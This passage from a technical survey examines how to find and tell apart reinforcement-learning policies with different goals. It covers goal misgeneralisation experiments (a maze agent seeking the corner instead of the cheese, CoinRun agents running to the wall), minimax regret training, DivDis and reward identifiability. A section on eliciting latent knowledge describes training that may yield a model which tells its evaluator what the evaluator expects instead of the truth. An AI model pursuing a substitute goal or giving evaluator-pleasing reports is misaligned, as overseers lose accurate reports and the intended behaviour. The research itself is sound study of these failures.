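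The same thing can happen with a single loss. In the two-minimum example, a run that starts at w = 1.5 with a step size of 0.1 ends at 1. With a step size of 0.9, the first step overshoots to −0.19 and the run ends at −1. Besides the boundary at 0, there is another wherever a single step lands exactly on 0, which happens at

w = √(1 + 1/α)

This is 3.32 for a step size of 0.1 and 1.45 for 0.9. Above a step size of 1, the minima become unstable, and runs bounce around instead of settling at either one.

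Jiménez-González and colleagues measured this sensitivity in a small MNIST network by training almost identical copies and recording how far apart their weights moved. They used every training image at each step to avoid sampling noise. With small step sizes, the distance never grew exponentially. With a step size of 10, it roughly doubled every epoch (one pass through the data) for about 30 epochs. Training was fastest at a step size of about 7.5, where nearly every starting point was sensitive. If nearly every point is a branch point, searching for branch points can't narrow down where to look. Like GRR's exponent, this test measures the separation of weights, not of behaviour.

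Other work suggests that different optimisers can find solutions that differ in more than their weights. *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This* (Pascanu, Lyle and colleagues, 2025) trained small networks on three scrambled versions of MNIST, one after another. A network trained with Shampoo, an optimiser that accounts for how weights interact, forgot less of the earlier versions than networks trained with two more common optimisers. It also represented the images in fewer dimensions, even when all the networks started from the same weights. *Neural network optimization strategies and the topography of the loss landscape* (2026) compared standard stochastic gradient descent with a method that estimates curvature. The two methods reached separate regions of parameter space, and the curvature method's solutions tended to perform worse on new data.

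The prisoner's dilemma shows a difference in strategy, and Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, found it in language models too. They removed the game's name and relabelled the two actions A and B, so that the models couldn't simply recall the usual advice. When each model learned to maximise its own reward with a standard algorithm, several different models all ended up defecting. LOLA would be impractical for models of this size, because its cost grows with the square of the number of parameters. The researchers instead used Advantage Alignment, which replaces the usual learning signal for agent 1's action at step t with

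A¹ₜ + βγ · A²ₜ · Σ_{k<t} γ^(t−k) A¹ₖ

A¹ₜ and A²ₜ measure how much better than expected step t turned out for each agent, β sets the strength of the extra term, and γ is the discount factor. Suppose agent 1 loses half a point by cooperating, agent 2 gains one point, and βγ is 0.5. If agent 1's values of A¹ from earlier steps add up to +2, the signal is −0.5 + 0.5 × 1 × 2 = 0.5, so training makes cooperation more likely. If they add up to −2, the signal is −1.5, and training makes cooperation less likely.

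With this rule, the models learned to cooperate with cooperative partners and to punish greedy ones. The game and its payoffs had not changed, but a list of strategies compiled from runs of the standard algorithm would have contained only defection.

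## Why different behaviour does not show different goals

Piche and colleagues' language models defected under one learning rule and cooperated under another. Both groups may have had the same goal, because a model that pursues only its own points will also cooperate with a partner that punishes greed. The cooperation therefore does not show that the models had come to care about their partners. A goal here means what a policy competently pursues, including in situations where the training reward and its substitutes favour different actions.

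Whether two policies behave the same way or differently, their goals can be the same or different. The table gives an example of each combination, using simulated mice in mazes that each contain one piece of cheese.

| | Same goal | Different goals |
|---|---|---|
| Different behaviour in training | Two mice reach the cheese by different routes | One mouse goes to the cheese, another to the nearest dead end |
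| Same behaviour in training | Two mice take the same route to the cheese | One mouse seeks the cheese, another the corner where the cheese always is |

Diversity scores measure differences in behaviour (the rows), not differences in goals (the columns). Anyone who confuses the two can count two routes to the cheese as two goals, or count a cheese-seeker and a corner-seeker as having the same goal. Few people would mistake each of RePPO's gaits for a separate goal, but the second mistake is hard to catch because nothing in training reveals it.

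### Cheese in the corner

The corner-seeking mouse comes from an experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent in randomly generated mazes that always had the cheese in the upper right corner. When they then put the cheese in random places, the agent ignored it and still found its way competently to the corner.

This is called goal misgeneralisation, where an agent keeps its abilities in a new situation but pursues a different goal from the one its reward was meant to teach. Getting lost or stuck in the new mazes would instead be a failure of capability. The behaviour was consistent across several seeds, so training more agents would not have exposed the problem.

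Suppose a search has produced both a cheese-seeker and a corner-seeker, and they break ties between equally short routes in the same way. They make the same moves in every training maze, so their state occupancies are equal and AutoQD's distance between them is zero. TrajeDi's divergence is also zero, and a DIAYN discriminator can identify which one is running no better than chance. MAP-Elites would put both in the same cell and keep only one. A sequential search that had already recorded the cheese-seeker would reject the corner-seeker as a copy, but would accept a second cheese-seeker that takes a longer route.

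The general argument has three steps:

1. A policy's behaviour in the training situations is compatible with many goals.
2. A diversity score calculated from that behaviour cannot separate goals that the behaviour leaves open.
3. A search meant to separate goals must therefore compare policies in situations where the candidate goals lead to different behaviour.

### What behaviour leaves open

The evidence for step 1 comes from research on inferring a reward from behaviour. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) shows exactly which rewards remain possible after an observer has seen unlimited data. If the observer sees only the trajectories of an optimal policy, the rewards in states the policy never visits could take any values that do not make entering those states worthwhile.

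For example, suppose a mouse always walks past a side room because going straight on is worth 10 points. The room may be empty, or it may hold a treasure worth 100 points behind a door that takes away 95 points when opened, which makes going in worth only 5. The mouse behaves the same way in both cases unless it starts inside the room.

Some of this ambiguity is harmless. Doubling every reward doesn't change which policy is best anywhere, so it hardly counts as a new goal. Langosco and colleagues borrow a distinction between this harmless kind and the kind in which two rewards agree in every situation observed so far but would lead to different behaviour in others. Cheese and corner are ambiguous in the second way. There was a similar ambiguity in the polytope of state occupancies, where one vertex is usually optimal for many rewards.

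Trained policies are seldom optimal, which could weaken step 1, because an agent that makes a mistake less often when it would lose more reward reveals how much it stands to lose. Skalse and colleagues prove that behaviour of this kind narrows down the reward considerably, but does not determine it in states the agent cannot reach. If training never generates a maze with cheese in the middle, the mouse cannot reach one, so step 1 holds even if the mouse makes mistakes.

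### What a better score cannot recover

The same paper shows that anything a program can compute from an object keeps that object's ambiguities, and step 2 follows from this. If cheese-seeking and corner-seeking produce the same trajectories, they also produce the same foot contacts, random features, learned codes and human judgements of similarity, so a longer descriptor or a better autoencoder doesn't help distinguish them.

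The result doesn't apply to a score that uses information beyond training behaviour, such as the network's internals. Gross and colleagues' networks behaved identically throughout a task but relied on different inputs. Their identical behaviour was earlier a reason not to count them as separate strategies, but a difference in inputs could be the only available sign that two policies have different goals.

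*Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) takes this approach with decision-tree policies, which people can read. One case study looks for goal misgeneralisation in a grid where the goal is always in the top right corner during training. If a tree never uses the goal's position, the policy can't be seeking the goal.

Large networks are much harder to interpret, and different parts may suggest different goals. In another of Langosco and colleagues' experiments, agents played CoinRun, a video game in which the coin was always against a wall at the right-hand end of the level. The trained network had one output that chose actions and another, the critic, that predicted future reward. The critic's predictions were highest beside the end wall, whether or not there was a coin. When the researchers made the wall passable, the agent went through it and kept moving right in all 114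 cases where it reached the wall. Someone who had inferred the agent's goal from the critic would have predicted that it would stop at the wall.

### Finding situations that separate the goals

Step 3 specifies where to look. In the mazes, the obvious test is to move the cheese and record what each policy reaches first. The numbers below are made-up results for 100 mazes.

| Policy | Cheese first | Corner first | Neither |
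|---|---|---|---|
| P | 96 | 3 | 1 |
| Q | 94 | 4 | 2 |
| R | 5 | 93 | 2 |
| S | 6 | 5 | 89 |

P and Q may take different routes, but this test shows no difference between their goals. R seeks the corner. S behaves unlike all the others only because it gets stuck, which is no evidence of an unusual goal. Recording results under each candidate goal, instead of comparing movements, avoids mistaking these differences in behaviour for differences in goals.

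Langosco and colleagues give a formal way to distinguish R from S. It compares the explanation that a policy is pursuing some reward with the explanation that it is following a fixed rule without a goal, given the policy's trajectory. In a small grid where any square could be the goal, the method gave a probability of 0.9999 that a corner-seeker like R was pursuing a reward, and about 0.07 for a policy that got stuck. The calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out that the definition of goal misgeneralisation requires low reward without formally specifying how low.

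A bigger difficulty is that the table can distinguish only goals that somebody has thought of. R might be seeking the corner, or just moving up and right whenever it can. Moving the coin in CoinRun showed that the agents weren't seeking the coin, but the passable wall was needed to distinguish "move right" from "go to the wall". In another test, agents that had learned to reach a yellow line had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line, and they chose the gem 89% of the time. Before colour and shape were separated, their behaviour fitted both "go to yellow things" and "go to lines".

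Each new environment can rule out some of the remaining goals, as Skalse and colleagues suggest. But they also prove that if rewards can depend on where an action leads, even knowing the exact value of every action in training does not constrain the expected reward of an action whose effects have since changed. The passable wall is such a change. So no finite set of tests can establish what a policy would pursue everywhere, though a few well-chosen tests can establish whether it follows the cheese.

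### How often must training separate the goals?

In practice the cheese might usually, but not always, be in the corner. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues studied this case in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025). They call a maze "distinguishing" if some policy that is optimal for the substitute goal does badly on the true one. In a non-distinguishing maze, every policy that is optimal for the substitute goal is also optimal for the true one, so training there can't discourage pursuing the substitute.

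Suppose returns lie between 0 and 1, and 1% of training mazes are distinguishing. A policy that always pursues the substitute loses at most 1 in each of those mazes and nothing in the others, so its average return is within 0.01 of the best. Training that only gets within 0.01 of the best return may therefore produce this policy. The set of near-optimal policies then includes policies with each goal, and a search for diversity within that set could find both, but a diversity score averaged over all the mazes would barely reflect the difference between them. If a cheese-seeker and a corner-seeker behave completely differently in 1% of mazes and identically in the rest, their Jensen-Shannon divergence is 0.007, while two cheese-seekers that take different routes in every maze can score 0.69.

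The paper's remedy is to train on the worst mazes instead of average ones. A policy's regret in a maze is the best possible return there minus its own. Minimax regret training looks for the policy with the smallest worst-case regret. A corner-seeker has a large regret in mazes where the cheese is far from the corner, so an adversary that chooses mazes to maximise regret will pick those. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that any policy whose worst-case regret is within ε of the smallest possible is also within ε of the best return after the mazes change. The proof assumes that the policy can observe which maze it is in, that the adversary can choose any maze, and that the reward is correct in all of them.

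The experiments testing this used three small grid worlds and varied the share of distinguishing mazes from 0.001% to 10%, with 0% and 100% for comparison. The last column of the table shows roughly how large the share had to be before agents learned the true goal from ordinary training on random mazes.

| Environment | True goal | Substitute | Share needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | Reach the cheese | Reach the corner | 10% |
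| Cheese on a Dish | Reach the cheese | Reach the dish | 1% |
| Keys and Chests | Open chests | Collect keys | 10% |

Below these shares, the policies still did well in ordinary mazes but collected the substitute in distinguishing ones, so they failed because they had learned the wrong goal, not because they lacked skill. The share needed evidently depends on the task, since Langosco and colleagues had found that placing the coin at random in 2% of CoinRun levels helped greatly. Longer training helped a little. On the dish task, with 0.1% distinguishing mazes, policies from ordinary training gradually learned the true goal after the usual 200 million steps. With smaller shares, even 1.5 billion steps of ordinary training did not match most of the regret-based methods.

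Those methods kept a store of mazes with high estimated regret and trained on them repeatedly. One version also edited stored mazes to make similar ones. In Cheese in the Corner, all the methods learned the true goal when 1% of mazes were distinguishing. The strongest version, which edited mazes and calculated the best possible return exactly, succeeded in all three environments at every share of distinguishing mazes above zero.

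Normally nobody can calculate that return, so a practical version uses the highest return the agent has achieved in the maze. In Keys and Chests, this made the adversary underestimate regret in mazes with few chests, because agents rarely did well there by luck. As a result, the version with editing did worse than ordinary training. When there were no distinguishing mazes to begin with, the methods failed unless the edits could create some.

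The adversary is useful for enumeration because nobody had to specify in advance that mice might prefer corners. The mazes it selects could serve as a test set for distinguishing cheese-seeking from corner-seeking policies in an archive. However, it has to select mazes for high regret, not merely low return. When it minimised return instead, about 80% of its stored mazes in most runs had cheese that no mouse could reach, and such mazes can't be used to distinguish between any goals.

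### DivDis: agreeing on known answers, disagreeing on new cases

An adversary that maximises regret needs the correct reward in every maze it picks. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) proposes DivDis, a method for classifiers that needs much less supervision. In the paper's example, a training set shows cows on grass and camels on sand, so a classifier can get every label right by using either the animal or the background. DivDis also uses unlabelled pictures of the kind the classifier will later be used on, including some cows on sand.

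DivDis trains one network with several outputs, called heads. Every head must predict the known labels correctly. On the unlabelled pictures, each pair of heads must make predictions that are statistically independent, so training minimises their mutual information, the quantity that DIAYN increases between skills and states. Asking simply for disagreement would not work as well, because a head could reverse all of another's answers on the new pictures while relying on the same features. Suppose the unlabelled set contains equal numbers of cows on grass, cows on sand, camels on grass and camels on sand, and head 1 goes by the animal:

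| Head 2 | Agreement with head 1 | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|
| Copies head 1 | 100% | 0.69 |
| Reverses head 1 | 0% | 0.69 |
| Goes by the background | 50% | 0 |

Once the heads differ, a person labels a few of the pictures the heads disagree on most, and DivDis keeps the head that gets the most right. One labelled picture of a cow in the desert may be enough to choose between them.

In the hardest tests, the labels and the misleading feature matched perfectly in training. In one training set, waterbirds appeared only over water and landbirds only over land. Lee and colleagues measured accuracy on whichever combination of bird and background a classifier handled worst. Two independently trained networks reached 34.8%, and using extra labels to choose between them raised this only to 36.0%. As with the hockey agents, changing the seed mostly reproduced the easy solution. DivDis, with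 two heads, reached 82.4%.

Lee and colleagues tested DivDis on images and text, and they describe the search for diverse reinforcement learning policies as a very different setting. To apply DivDis there, one could treat the training mazes as labelled data and mazes with the cheese elsewhere as unlabelled data. The policies would have to earn a high return in the training mazes and behave independently in the others. Adapting the method in this way would require three changes.

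- The comparison could not use individual actions, because two cheese-seekers on different routes may look independent. It could use the square where each mouse ends up. If the cheese is equally likely to be in any of 100 squares, two cheese-seekers always finish together, and their mutual information is log 100, or 4.6 nats. A cheese-seeker and a corner-seeker have a mutual information of zero.
- Something would have to rule out incompetence. A mouse that wanders at random in the new mazes is also independent of a cheese-seeker. A classifier always gives some answer, but a policy can fail to do anything sensible, so the search would need a test of goal pursuit that works without knowing the goal.
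- DivDis has an optional penalty that stops a head from giving one answer to every unlabelled picture. Applied to final squares, it would penalise the corner-seeker, which is exactly the policy the search is supposed to find.

The new mazes must also be ones in which pursuing different goals leads to different behaviour. If the unlabelled set had only cows on grass and camels on sand, a head that classified by animal and a head that classified by background would make the same predictions. DivDis can be used without naming the competing goals, but someone still has to supply situations that distinguish them.

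### When nobody can check the answer

A person can easily say whether the mouse should have gone to the cheese, but some questions are too hard for anyone to check, so even a few labels are unavailable. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) studies the problem of training an AI system to report its beliefs honestly, including beliefs about things its developers can't observe. In one example, a system learns to predict whether code is correct from an engineer's labels, all of which are right. It could learn to report whether the code is correct or what the engineer would say. These reports differ only when the code has a bug too subtle for the engineer to notice.

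The central result applies to any goals, not only honesty. Let U be the training objective and Ũ a substitute. Suppose that:

- in every training situation, U and Ũ have exactly the same optimal policies;
- in some other situation, every policy that is optimal for Ũ is very bad for U;
- training may return any agent that is optimal throughout the training situations.

Training may then return an agent that pursues Ũ. The proof is that an agent that is optimal for Ũ everywhere is also optimal for U in training, so training does not rule it out. Friedl and colleagues apply this to an evaluator who makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, and conclude that training may produce a system that imitates the evaluator instead of answering honestly. They prove a stronger result for an evaluator whose mistakes in training follow a pattern the system can learn. Under some technical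 conditions, every agent that is optimal in training then gives the evaluator's answer even when it believes something else.

For the error-free evaluator, the theorem establishes only a possibility and gives no probability. The result depends mostly on the third assumption, called indifference, which is that, for all the developers know, training could return either agent. The theorem doesn't apply to a developer who had good reason to expect cheese-seekers, or to one who trained on a network's internals as well as its behaviour. It also assumes perfectly optimal agents, which real training doesn't produce, although the minimax regret study shows that the same problem arises with imperfect ones.

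Two goals can fit the training behaviour equally well even though training is much more likely to produce one of them. The agents that Langosco and colleagues trained preferred colour to shape, and the same substitute goals appeared with different seeds. In the dish task, Abdel Sadek and colleagues had deliberately made the dish more prominent by repeating its position six times in the agent's observations. When they included it only once, even ordinary training was fairly good at teaching the agent to seek the cheese with very few mazes that distinguished it from the dish. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tries to predict from an agent's training history which goal it will pursue.

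## Whether the policies found are those that training would produce

An enumeration method can find both a cheese-seeker and a corner-seeker without revealing whether training nearly always returns the same one. Three separate claims about a policy are easy to run together:

- **Existence:** some setting of the network's weights produces the policy.
- **Reachability:** at least one seed makes the training setup return it.
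- **Probability:** the setup returns it for a certain share of seeds.

Only a search that leaves the training setup unchanged gives direct evidence that training can reach the policies found, and most of the methods covered so far change some part of that setup.

| Search | What it changes | What a found policy establishes |
|---|---|---|
| MAP-Elites | The optimiser | Existence |
| RePPO, DOMiNO, RSPO | The reward | Existence |
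| Ridge Rider | The starting point and the direction of each step | Existence |
| Repeated seeds | Nothing | Reachability and, with enough runs, a rough probability |

Whether a policy can exist at all depends on the network. For example, the six-legged robot's archive holds settings of 36 rhythm parameters, and a neural network trained with PPO may not be able to produce the same gaits. The first agent in each of the two hockey searches is an exception to the table. The first round of a sequential search has nothing to exclude yet, so each of these agents counts as one more ordinary seed.

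Ridge Rider is by design the furthest from ordinary training. Parker-Holder and colleagues built it for cases where gradient descent settles on easier solutions and won't find the desired ones. If only Ridge Rider finds a policy, that is a reason to think ordinary training seldom produces it. Any answer about what training would produce holds for only one setup, since a different optimiser can branch in different places.

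### What twenty seeds can rule out

If a setup returns a strategy with probability p, the chance that n independent runs all miss it is (1 − p)ⁿ. For 20 runs, this falls to 5% at

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/20) = 0.139

At 95% confidence, a strategy absent from 20 runs could still have a probability of up to about 14% per run. Lowering that limit to 1% takes 299 runs without the strategy, and lowering it to 0.1% takes about 3,000. A round of the hockey search took 84 minutes on average, so 299 runs of that length would keep one computer busy for 17 days.

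The limit applies to a strategy that somebody named before looking at the results. If a setup returns each of five strategies with probability 20%, 20 runs will miss a given strategy 1.2% of the time, but at least one of the five almost 6% of the time.

The Good–Turing estimate, named after the mathematicians I. J. Good and Alan Turing, addresses a different question, which is how much probability all the unseen strategies have together. It is

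N₁ / N

where N is the number of runs and N₁ is the number of strategies that appeared exactly once. To see why this is reasonable, set aside each run in turn and check whether the other runs contain its strategy. If they don't, that run would have been a surprise, and N₁/N is the share of surprises. Counts of 9, 8, 1, 1 and 1 would give 3/20, so the next run would have roughly a 15% chance of producing something new.

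Of the 20 ordinary hockey agents that Fuchs and colleagues trained, 9 used one strategy and 11 used another. No strategy appeared exactly once, so the estimated chance that the next ordinary run returns a new strategy is zero. Yet training with an altered reward produced eight more ways to score. Both results can be right, because the estimate covers only what the ordinary setup will return next, not how many strategies the game allows.

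Fuchs and colleagues point out that if a few strategies are clearly better than the rest, an ideal algorithm will always return those few. Some of the eight may be absent from the ordinary runs because they score less often, and others because they are harder to learn, but we can't tell which from the counts.

The estimate of zero could also be wrong. If the setup produced a third kind of shot 5% of the time, a set of 20 runs would miss it 36% of the time, and the estimate would then usually still be zero. The estimate also depends on the similarity measure. If a difference of one centimetre in average shot position counted as a new strategy, all 20 agents would probably be unique, and the same runs would give an estimate of 100%.

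### Resuming ordinary training from a found policy

One could continue ordinary training from a found policy and see whether its strategy persists, rather than wait for a rare strategy to turn up. Ridge Rider allows something similar, since it can switch to gradient descent after following a ridge. If the policy soon changes to another strategy, ordinary training is unlikely to return the original one, unless it happens to stop before the change. A policy that stays the same is stable, but training from random weights might still never reach it.

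In the two-parameter example used to explain Ridge Rider, descent that resumes near the minimum at (0, 2) always returns to it, but descent that starts near the origin almost never reaches it.

In reinforcement learning, the test of stability can mislead. An agent that already meets the hockey study's rule for stopping training would pass untested, because training would stop immediately. PPO and SAC train a critic alongside the policy, but a policy from a MAP-Elites archive may come without one. An untrained critic's bad predictions could then ruin a policy that would otherwise have been stable.

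### How much room a policy takes up

Some researchers try to estimate how likely training is to produce a solution from its volume, the amount of parameter space in which networks behave that way. According to the volume hypothesis, gradient descent finds each kind of solution about as often as random sampling would among networks with low training loss. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025) notes that this could explain why some minima never occur in practice, since their volume is too small.

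Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) calculates each training step from a small random batch of the data. In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, Mingard (2020) compared how often SGD found a particular function with how likely random weights that fit the training data were to give that function. The first probability depended mainly on the second. The optimiser, batch size and step size made smaller differences.

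Later results are more mixed. Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, used networks whose weights are all +1 or −1, so the number of possible networks is finite. They estimated how accuracy on new images is distributed among the networks that classify every training image correctly. Their program takes a random walk through the weights, with a penalty that makes it less likely to revisit combinations of training and test accuracy it has visited often. The
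 penalty needed to even out the visits shows how common each combination is. The table gives test accuracy on MNIST for their basic network, in percent.

| Training images | Typical random network that fits | SGD | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5 | 55.9 | 27.4 |
| 300 | 66.6 | 78.3 | 11.7 |
| 600 | 75.0 | 81.7 | 6.7 |

With 30 images, SGD returned networks quite unlike most of those that fit the data, so volume would have predicted the outcome of training poorly. The accuracy gap generally narrowed with more data, although for a deeper network it widened slightly, from 6.5 to 7.1 points, between 300 and 600 images. Even equal accuracy wouldn't prove that the two methods return the same functions. *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (2025) proves that the volume hypothesis fails for matrix factorisation, a simple model of a neural network, when the network is wide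 compared with its depth.

Volume is also hard to measure. Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, start from a trained network and move its weights in a random direction until its outputs have changed by a set amount. If r is the distance moved and n is the number of weights, the volume is proportional to the average of rⁿ over all directions. Their smallest network has 4,810 weights, so a direction in which r is 1% larger contributes almost 10²¹ times as much. A random sample nearly always misses the few directions that contribute most of the volume, and the estimate is typically too small by millions of orders of magnitude.

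Scherlis and Belrose improved the estimate by sampling flat directions more often, but they can't tell how accurate it is. For Pythia 31M, a small language model, they put the chance of drawing an equivalent network at random at about one in 10^360,000,000. The estimates are more useful for comparing networks than as absolute numbers. An image classifier deliberately trained to do badly on new images had a smaller volume than a normal one, as they expected.

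But even an exact volume wouldn't be the probability that training returns a policy. Scherlis and Belrose distinguish a region of networks with low loss from a basin, the set of all starting points from which training flows into that region. In the two-parameter example, the curvatures are 8 and 1 at the minimum (1, 0), and 4 and 2 at (0, 2). The area of a small low-loss region depends on the product of the curvatures, which is 8 at both minima, so the regions are the same size. Yet descent from near the origin almost always ends at an x minimum. Measuring the set of initial weights that lead to a given behaviour would give almost exactly the right probability, and Scherlis and Belrose suggest this as future work.

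The invented maze has the same problem. The ten-step routes A, B and C each have 4³⁰ deterministic policies that follow them, and the twelve-step route D has 4²⁸. A policy chosen uniformly at random from these would have about a 33% chance of following each of A, B and C, and a 2% chance of following D, but the trained agents mostly took A and never took C. The volume experiments above used fixed data, whereas a maze agent's data depends on the route it already tends to take.

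### Which saddles ordinary training passes

Theory can sometimes predict the path that training takes. Zhang, Saxe and Latham (2025), in *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures*, study networks that start with very small weights and often pass close to a series of saddles. At each saddle, the network computes a function that a smaller network could compute. The smaller network needs one hidden unit at first, then two, and so on. The loss hardly changes near a saddle, then drops quickly as the network moves to the next.

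For a two-layer linear network, they can say which way it leaves the first saddle. The weights grow exponentially in several directions, at rates s₁ > s₂ and so on, which depend on how strongly the inputs and the desired outputs are related in each direction. If the weights start at a size of about ε, then by the time the fastest direction has grown to about 1, the others have reached only about

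ε^(1 − s₂/s₁)

With ε = 0.0001 and s₂ half of s₁, this is 0.01, so the network leaves the saddle almost exactly along the fastest direction. That direction also has the most negative curvature, which makes it Ridge Rider's first ridge. In such a network, ordinary training is more likely to return a solution that Ridge Rider reaches along this ridge than one it reaches along the thirtieth.

*Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Deep Linear Networks* (2021) proved that training goes from the saddle at the origin to a second, slightly more complex one, and conjectured the rest of the sequence. *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Diagonal Linear Networks* (2023) gave an algorithm that computes every saddle and the time of every jump for a very simple model in which each input's coefficient is the product of two weights. *Gradient Flow Dynamics and Implicit Bias of Diagonal Linear Networks* (2026) extended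 this to deeper versions of that model with more general starting weights.

For more typical deep networks, the Hessian at the origin may have no negative eigenvalues. In *Saddle-To-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks*, Bantzis, Simon and Jacot (2026) replace its eigenvectors with "escape directions", along which gradient descent leaves the origin. They prove that a single component dominates the weights of the deeper layers in the best escape direction.

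All these results are about learning from fixed data with small initial weights. With larger initial weights, the same networks can learn smoothly without pausing near any saddle. The theory also describes the typical path, so it doesn't give the probability of a rare one.

Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026), in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, developed a related theory for reinforcement learning. Their idealised learner doesn't follow a gradient. It spreads probability over all the possible weights and updates it after each episode. After n episodes, it favours the kind of policy with the lowest value of roughly

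n·G + λ·log n

where G is the policy's regret and λ, the local learning coefficient, is larger for more complex policies, which have less room around them in parameter space. Suppose a simple policy has G = 0.1 and λ = 10, and a complex one has G = 0 and λ = 30. After 1,000 episodes, the totals are 169 and 207, so the learner favours the simple policy. After 2,000 they are 276 and 228, and it has switched to the complex one.

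Elliott and colleagues saw similar stages in an agent trained with ordinary policy gradients. The agent had to find cheese that was in the top left corner in about a third of episodes and in a random place in the rest. At first it moved up and left with equal probability. Later it headed for the top left region, passing through the cheese on the way when it could, and finally it went straight to the cheese. At each transition, regret fell sharply and the estimate of λ rose. Stopping training in the middle stage would produce something close to a corner-seeker, so the probability of each policy also depends on how long training lasts.

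### Predicting preferences from the training history

In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Jason Ross Brown and Edward James Young predict an agent's preferences from what it was trained on, without using the geometry. Their agents learned with PPO to reach an object in random 8 × 8 mazes. The object had one of three colours and one of four shapes. Reaching it gave a reward of 1, and every other step gave −0.1. Some agents trained on one object, and others trained on one and then a second. Some mazes also contained a distractor, an object that gave no reward. Of the 298 agents, 108 trained without distractors and 190 with them.

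Each test maze contained two objects. The tests covered every pair from a set of 24 objects, some with a new colour or shape, which gave 276 test environments. Every agent played 100 episodes in each environment, and the researchers recorded how often it reached each object first and how often it reached neither.

They first checked whether the agents had coherent preferences at all. They gave each object a score for each agent, like a chess rating, such that

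P(A before B) = σ(score of A − score of B)

where σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, as in DOMiNO. They fitted the scores to three-quarters of an agent's pairs and used them to predict which object it would choose more often in the rest. Leaving out near-ties, the predictions were right for 89.7% of pairs. This figure measures how consistent the agents were. It doesn't measure how well their training predicts their preferences, because the scores came from watching the same agents choose.

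Shape usually affected the agents' preferences more than colour did, and the cross had the strongest effect. An agent trained on a red cross strongly preferred crosses to red things, while one trained on a red diamond preferred red things and only weakly favoured diamonds. Preferences from the first stage persisted through the second. If both objects were red, the second stage mostly strengthened the preference for red, and the agent learned to value the new shape much less than it otherwise would have.

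The model that predicts all this, which Brown and Young call latent policy gradients, replaces a network of 4.8 million weights with ten numbers, w. An object's value is

v = φ · S w

where φ lists the object's features and S is a table that sets how quickly each feature gains value and how far training on one affects another. The probabilities of reaching object a, object b or neither are proportional to exp(v_a), exp(v_b) and 1. For each stage of training, the model adjusts w by gradient ascent to increase

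p + τ·h(p)

where p is the probability of reaching the rewarded object, and h is the entropy of reaching it or not, which stops p from going all the way to 1. The second stage starts from the w that the first one left behind. The model has 57 adjustable settings, including S and τ, and all the agents share them.

Without distractors, each stage raises the value of its object to 1/τ, which is 1.43 for the fitted τ of 0.698. The table shows each feature's value under the fitted S, assuming for simplicity that w starts at zero and every stage runs to completion.

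| Training | Red | Cross | Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross | 0.47 | 0.97 | −0.05 |
| Red diamond | 0.80 | −0.20 | 0.63 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 1.07 | 0.36 | 0.60 |

In the last row, the red cross is already worth 0.60 when the second stage begins, so its value has to rise by only 0.83. Red gets part of this increase, and the cross ends with just over a third of the value it has in the first row.

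Brown and Young compared the model with simpler and more complicated models. The table gives the average divergence between predicted and actual choices, so lower numbers are better. The first column is for training histories left out of the fitting. For the second, the researchers fitted each model to one-stage agents and tested it on two-stage agents. For the third, they fitted each model without distractors and tested it with distractors.

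| Model | New histories | Two stages | Distractors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latent policy gradients | 0.153 | 0.185 | 0.154 |
| Ignores the order of the stages | 0.155 | 0.202 | 0.158 |
| Adds values for pairs of features | 0.164 | 0.201 | 0.165 |
| No effect of one feature on another | 0.179 | 0.207 | 0.176 |
| Uses only the last stage | 0.207 | 0.264 | 0.190 |
| Equal probabilities for all outcomes | 0.368 | 0.378 | 0.366 |

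Earlier stages clearly matter, since using only the last one is much worse. Their order matters less. Ignoring it made almost no difference for new histories, though it did more harm when the models had never seen a two-stage agent. On the data used for fitting, the model predicted the preferred object for 87.7% of pairs, or 79.0% excluding episodes in which the agent reached neither object. Part of the remaining error comes from adding up features. Even with separate feature values fitted to each agent's choices, the divergence would be 0.125, compared with the model's 0.151 on the same data.

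Of these approaches, this one comes closest to predicting what a new training setup will return, but it has only been tried with one algorithm, one type of network and one kind of maze. The researchers also had to know which features might matter and needed many trained agents to fit the model.

Brown and Young trained each agent with only one seed, which is the main limit on estimating probabilities. If a history produces cross-seekers with 70% of seeds and red-seekers with 30%, a single agent can't show that split. They argue that the many combinations of colour and shape partly make up for this. For instance, red and blue each use one channel of the image, so an agent trained on a red cross and one trained on a blue cross are almost like two seeds of the same history. But by the calculation used for the hockey agents, a preference absent from two seeds could still have a probability of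 up to 78%.
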